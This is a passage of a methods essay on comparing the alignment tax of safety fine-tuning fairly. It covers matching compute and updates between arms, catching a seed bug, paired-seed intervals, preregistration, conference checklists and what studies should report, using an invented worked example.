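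| Arm | Unique examples | Epochs | Tokens per run | Data FLOPs (10¹⁷) | Search runs | Final seeds | Total FLOPs (10¹⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.24 |
| Benign control | 3,200 | 2 | 3.2M | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Equal updates, public | 3,200 | 2 | 3.2M | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Equal updates, self-written | 3,200 | 2 | 3.2M | 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Equal cost, public | 3,200 | 2 | 3.2M | 0 | 7 | 5 | 14.4 |
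| Equal cost, self-written | 3,200 | 2 | 3.2M | 4.8 | 3 | 5 | 14.4 |

The public answers get seven search runs and the self-written answers only three, because making the self-written data used up the compute for the other four. These are the results, averaged over the final seeds:

| Arm | Harmful requests fulfilled | Mathematics | Loss against untouched model | Loss against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
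| Untouched model | 40% | 70.0 | – | – |
| Benign control | 38% | 67.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Equal updates, public | 5% | 62.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Equal updates, self-written | 5% | 66.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal cost, public | 5% | 68.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Equal cost, self-written | 5% | 67.0 | 3.0 | – |

With equal updates, the public answers have twice the tax of the self-written ones. Based on the control, three points of each tax come from further training, which leaves five points due to the public safety data and one due to the self-written data. With equal cost, the ranking reverses, and the public answers have half the tax of the self-written ones. The larger search found a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8, which produced the same behaviour with much less damage.

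The two results are compatible. The public answers harm the model's mathematical ability more at the original settings, but a developer with this budget should still use them. A paper titled "Which method has the lower alignment tax?" that reported only one of these comparisons would mislead readers who needed the other.

Both results have weaknesses. The control's answers came from the larger model, so it matches the public answers better than the self-written ones. If learning another model's style itself does damage, the control lost more than a control with self-written answers would have, and the one-point loss attributed to the self-written safety data is an underestimate. The equal-compute result depends on counting no compute for generating the public data. Generating one answer per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, nearly as much as two search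 runs. A developer who planned to reuse the self-written data for several models could divide the compute used to generate it among them.

### Checking that seeds do anything

Running several seeds helps only if the seed changes the run. In Li's comparison of DPO with 19 variants, the program mistakenly passed no seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples, so the sampler always used its default seed of 0. Runs of the same offline method with different seeds therefore started from the same weights, saw the same examples in the same order and usually produced identical models. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

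Li found the bug after the experiments, fixed it and retrained five methods:

| Method, 1.5 billion parameters | Score before the fix | Scores of three seeds after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 |

The average ranking did not change, but the old DPO and SimPO scores were each higher than all three of their new scores. The old runs were identical, so they showed no variation and made lucky scores look exact.

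The largest standard deviation Li reports after the fix is 2.01 points, for DPO at 3 billion parameters. This is half the distance between the only two scores, 16.45% and 12.43%. The usual formula for a sample standard deviation gives 2.84, and even that is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.3 to 90 points. So 2.01 is not an upper limit on how much runs can differ.

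The bug also makes it unclear what the variation across seeds measures in the main 20-method comparison. Twelve of the methods had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds, which suggests that their training runs were identical. Yet every method's accuracy varies across seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points.

Training for a few steps with two seeds and comparing the losses would have caught the problem. If the losses match to the last digit, the seed probably isn't reaching the code that should use it.

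### Paired seeds and intervals

When two arms train on the same prompts, the same seed can give both the same prompt order. An order that happens to suit one arm will often suit the other, so subtracting the scores seed by seed removes some of the luck. These are the invented scores behind the equal-cost comparison:

| Seed | Public answers | Self-written answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 1.8 |
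| 2 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 68.5 | 67.0 | 1.5 |

A 95% interval for the average difference is

d ± t × s/√n,

where d is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of pairs and t is a multiplier that depends on n. Here s is 0.43 and t is 2.78 for five pairs, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.0 points. Treating the ten runs as unrelated would give 0.2 to 2.8. Pairing helps only if the arms share some randomness. Giving two unrelated datasets the same seed number achieves nothing.

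This interval covers variation between training runs but not the choice of test questions, which can also matter a lot. In Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO with filtered fine-tuning, GRPO's lead on the curated prompts was consistent across the three seeds (12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points). But the 95% interval around the average of 10.9 runs from 6.7 to 15.1, probably because the test had only 300 problems, and more seeds would have narrowed it very little.

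The machine used for testing can also affect results. Chaudhry got identical answers when retesting a model on the same machine, but on another machine 6–10% of problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Testing both models in a pair on one machine would keep this from adding to the difference between them.

### When a study finds no significant tax

A non-significant result may mean that there is no tax, or that the study was too small to detect one. In the worked study, the self-written safety data appeared to lower the mathematics score by one point compared with the control. If the five differences have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6. The tax is then not significant, but a tax of two points would fit the data as well as no tax.

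To support a claim that the tax is negligible, researchers should decide beforehand the largest tax they could accept, then check that the whole interval lies below it. The self-written data passes with a limit of three points but not with a limit of two. Detecting a real one-point tax 80% of the time would take about 16 pairs of runs.

Li found that no variant significantly beat DPO. ORPO's lead over DPO failed the corrected test, but the uncorrected 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so the data don't rule out a lead of several points.

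### Preregistration in practice

In a preregistered study, researchers record their hypotheses and their standard of evidence before they see any results. This prevents them from choosing the most flattering matching rule, test or checkpoint afterwards. Chaudhry's study is a useful example because its appendix quotes the original preregistration and lists the study's departures from it.

Chaudhry committed the hypotheses and success criterion on 7 September 2026, added predictions on 12 September and started training on 13 September. Each hypothesis came with results that would count against it. A difference between two arms would count only if it met both of these conditions:

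- On the 300 test problems, it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds.
- It had the same sign on a separate set of 200 harder problems.

| Comparison | Test difference | Threshold | Harder problems | Met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO minus filtered fine-tuning, curated prompts | +10.9 | 2.8 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Mixed minus easy prompts, filtered fine-tuning | +3.7 | 2.1 | +1.8 | Yes |
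| Mixed minus easy prompts, GRPO | +4.4 | 5.6 | −3.0 | No |
| Curated minus mixed prompts, filtered fine-tuning | −2.7 | 2.1 | +1.2 | No |

Chaudhry had predicted that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but reported that it did not. Without the written criterion, a researcher would have been tempted to present GRPO's 4.4-point gain from mixed prompts as a success, since it is larger than the 3.7-point gain that passed.

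Under the protocol, a run's unadjusted score also shouldn't be used as a headline number if more than 5% of its answers hit the length limit. Every GRPO run on the curated and mixed prompts exceeded 5%, which a looser study could have missed. Chaudhry therefore recalculated GRPO's lead over filtered fine-tuning on the curated prompts, counting every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. GRPO still led by 7.8 points.

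Chaudhry preregistered identical sampling budgets on the curated prompts, but GRPO drew more responses than filtered fine-tuning. Chaudhry discloses this in the appendix but not in the log of deviations. The two comparisons with equal rollouts were added after the test results were known.

The criterion, which Chaudhry says is not a formal significance test, suits a small study better than a large one. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between two equally good arms with three seeds each would exceed the threshold about 7% of the time, and requiring the difference to have the same sign on the harder problems roughly halves that rate. But the threshold doesn't shrink as seeds are added. With ten seeds per arm, a difference would have to be more than four standard errors to count, so the study would miss many real but small taxes. Reporting an interval and specifying a smallest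 difference of interest would avoid this.

### What existing checklists leave out

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. Three of the 16 items in the 2026 version concern training budgets. Authors must state whether they give the training details, including hyperparameters and how they chose them. They must state whether they report error bars, and should explain which sources of variation those cover. They must also state whether they report the compute for their experiments, and should disclose whether the whole project took more, for example on failed runs. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, and the instructions list the compute needed for error bars as an acceptable reason.

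NeurIPS (2021) introduced this checklist with advice from dozens of researchers, and based it partly on an earlier one for reproducibility. Dodge and colleagues had extended the same earlier list in 2019, asking authors to report the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, how they chose among them and how the best score grows with the search budget. None of the 50 papers they checked reported everything on their list. Of those papers, 92% described how they split their data and 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 14% gave running times and 8% gave the ranges searched. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, includes similar items and adds the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

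These lists are mainly designed to let someone else repeat an experiment, and a repeatable experiment can still be an unfair one. In the example that opened the discussion of budgets, the team could describe every setting, add error bars and state its compute, and so answer "yes" to all three NeurIPS items, without mentioning that one model had trained ten times as long. The items on compute and training details also don't require authors to:

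- state which quantity they matched between arms, and why;
- include a control for further training;
- separate unique examples from repeated ones, or prompt tokens from response tokens;
- compare the search budgets of the different methods;
- count compute that other people used to make the data.

Publishing matched retests may also be difficult. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines have a category for negative results, but the results must be surprising and supported by deeper analysis than an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped. A careful study showing that a reported alignment tax was an artefact of unequal training steps could qualify, but one that only confirmed a small tax with a proper control might not.

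### What to report

An alignment study should state its question and matching rule, then give the following for every arm, including the controls:

- unique prompts and unique examples;
- epochs;
- update steps, with the batch size and learning-rate schedule;
- prompt tokens and response tokens, counting repeats;
- rollouts, and which model wrote them;
- FLOPs per run and for the whole project, with GPU-hours and the type of GPU;
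- configurations tried, including abandoned ones;
- the selection rule, and the data used to apply it;
- seeds, with the score of each;
- all costs of making the data, including generation, filtering, judging, human labels and any reward model.

Most of this information fits in one table. Chaudhry's budget table lists prompts, rollouts, training tokens and steps for each arm, and a second table lists GPU-hours. The arms and controls took 212.1 GPU-hours. Discarded runs, shared sampling and tests of the original model brought the project's total to 252.7, so leaving them out would have understated its compute by 16%.

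### Objections and a cheaper minimum

The arithmetic of examples, epochs and tokens makes full matching impossible, but a study needs to match only the quantity its question requires. As with unequal search, a mismatch that favoured the losing method can't explain its loss. If the mismatch favoured the winner, one extra run of the losing method with a larger budget can show how much it matters.

Expense is a weaker objection to repeated runs for small models than for large ones. Li's project of about 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705, and the 100 runs of DPO and its variants took only 30 of those hours. But ten runs at 7 billion parameters took 58 hours, and costs keep rising with size. Africa and Mani used five seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters and a single seed at 70 billion. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge the expense and environmental impact of repeated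 runs, but ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

Small models can't fully replace large ones in a comparison. In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Africa and Mani found signs that the effects of consistency training also change at 70 billion, although those results are exploratory. Small runs are still a good way to find bugs, estimate variation and discard poor settings before a few runs at full size.

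A laboratory tunes its whole recipe, mixes safety data with everything else and has no use for a model trained on travel questions, so the equal-cost comparison is the right one for its purposes. A control becomes useful when the laboratory wants to know why a new recipe made its model worse. It can then rerun the full recipe with the safety examples replaced by harmless ones of similar length and style. This keeps the experiment close to normal practice.

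A team without enough compute for the full design could test one method with eight runs. It would train the aligned model and a benign control with three seeds each, then run each once more at a fifth of the learning rate. The extra runs would roughly indicate whether the tax depends on harsh settings. For the invented 5-billion-parameter model, this would take 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a fifth of the compute for the full worked study. If the differences between arms again had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the interval from three pairs would extend 3.2 points either way. That would be enough to detect the five-point loss from the public safety data, but not the one-point loss from the self-written data.

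If even eight runs are too many, the team can still fill in the reporting list, which requires no further training, and say which way each mismatch could have biased the result.
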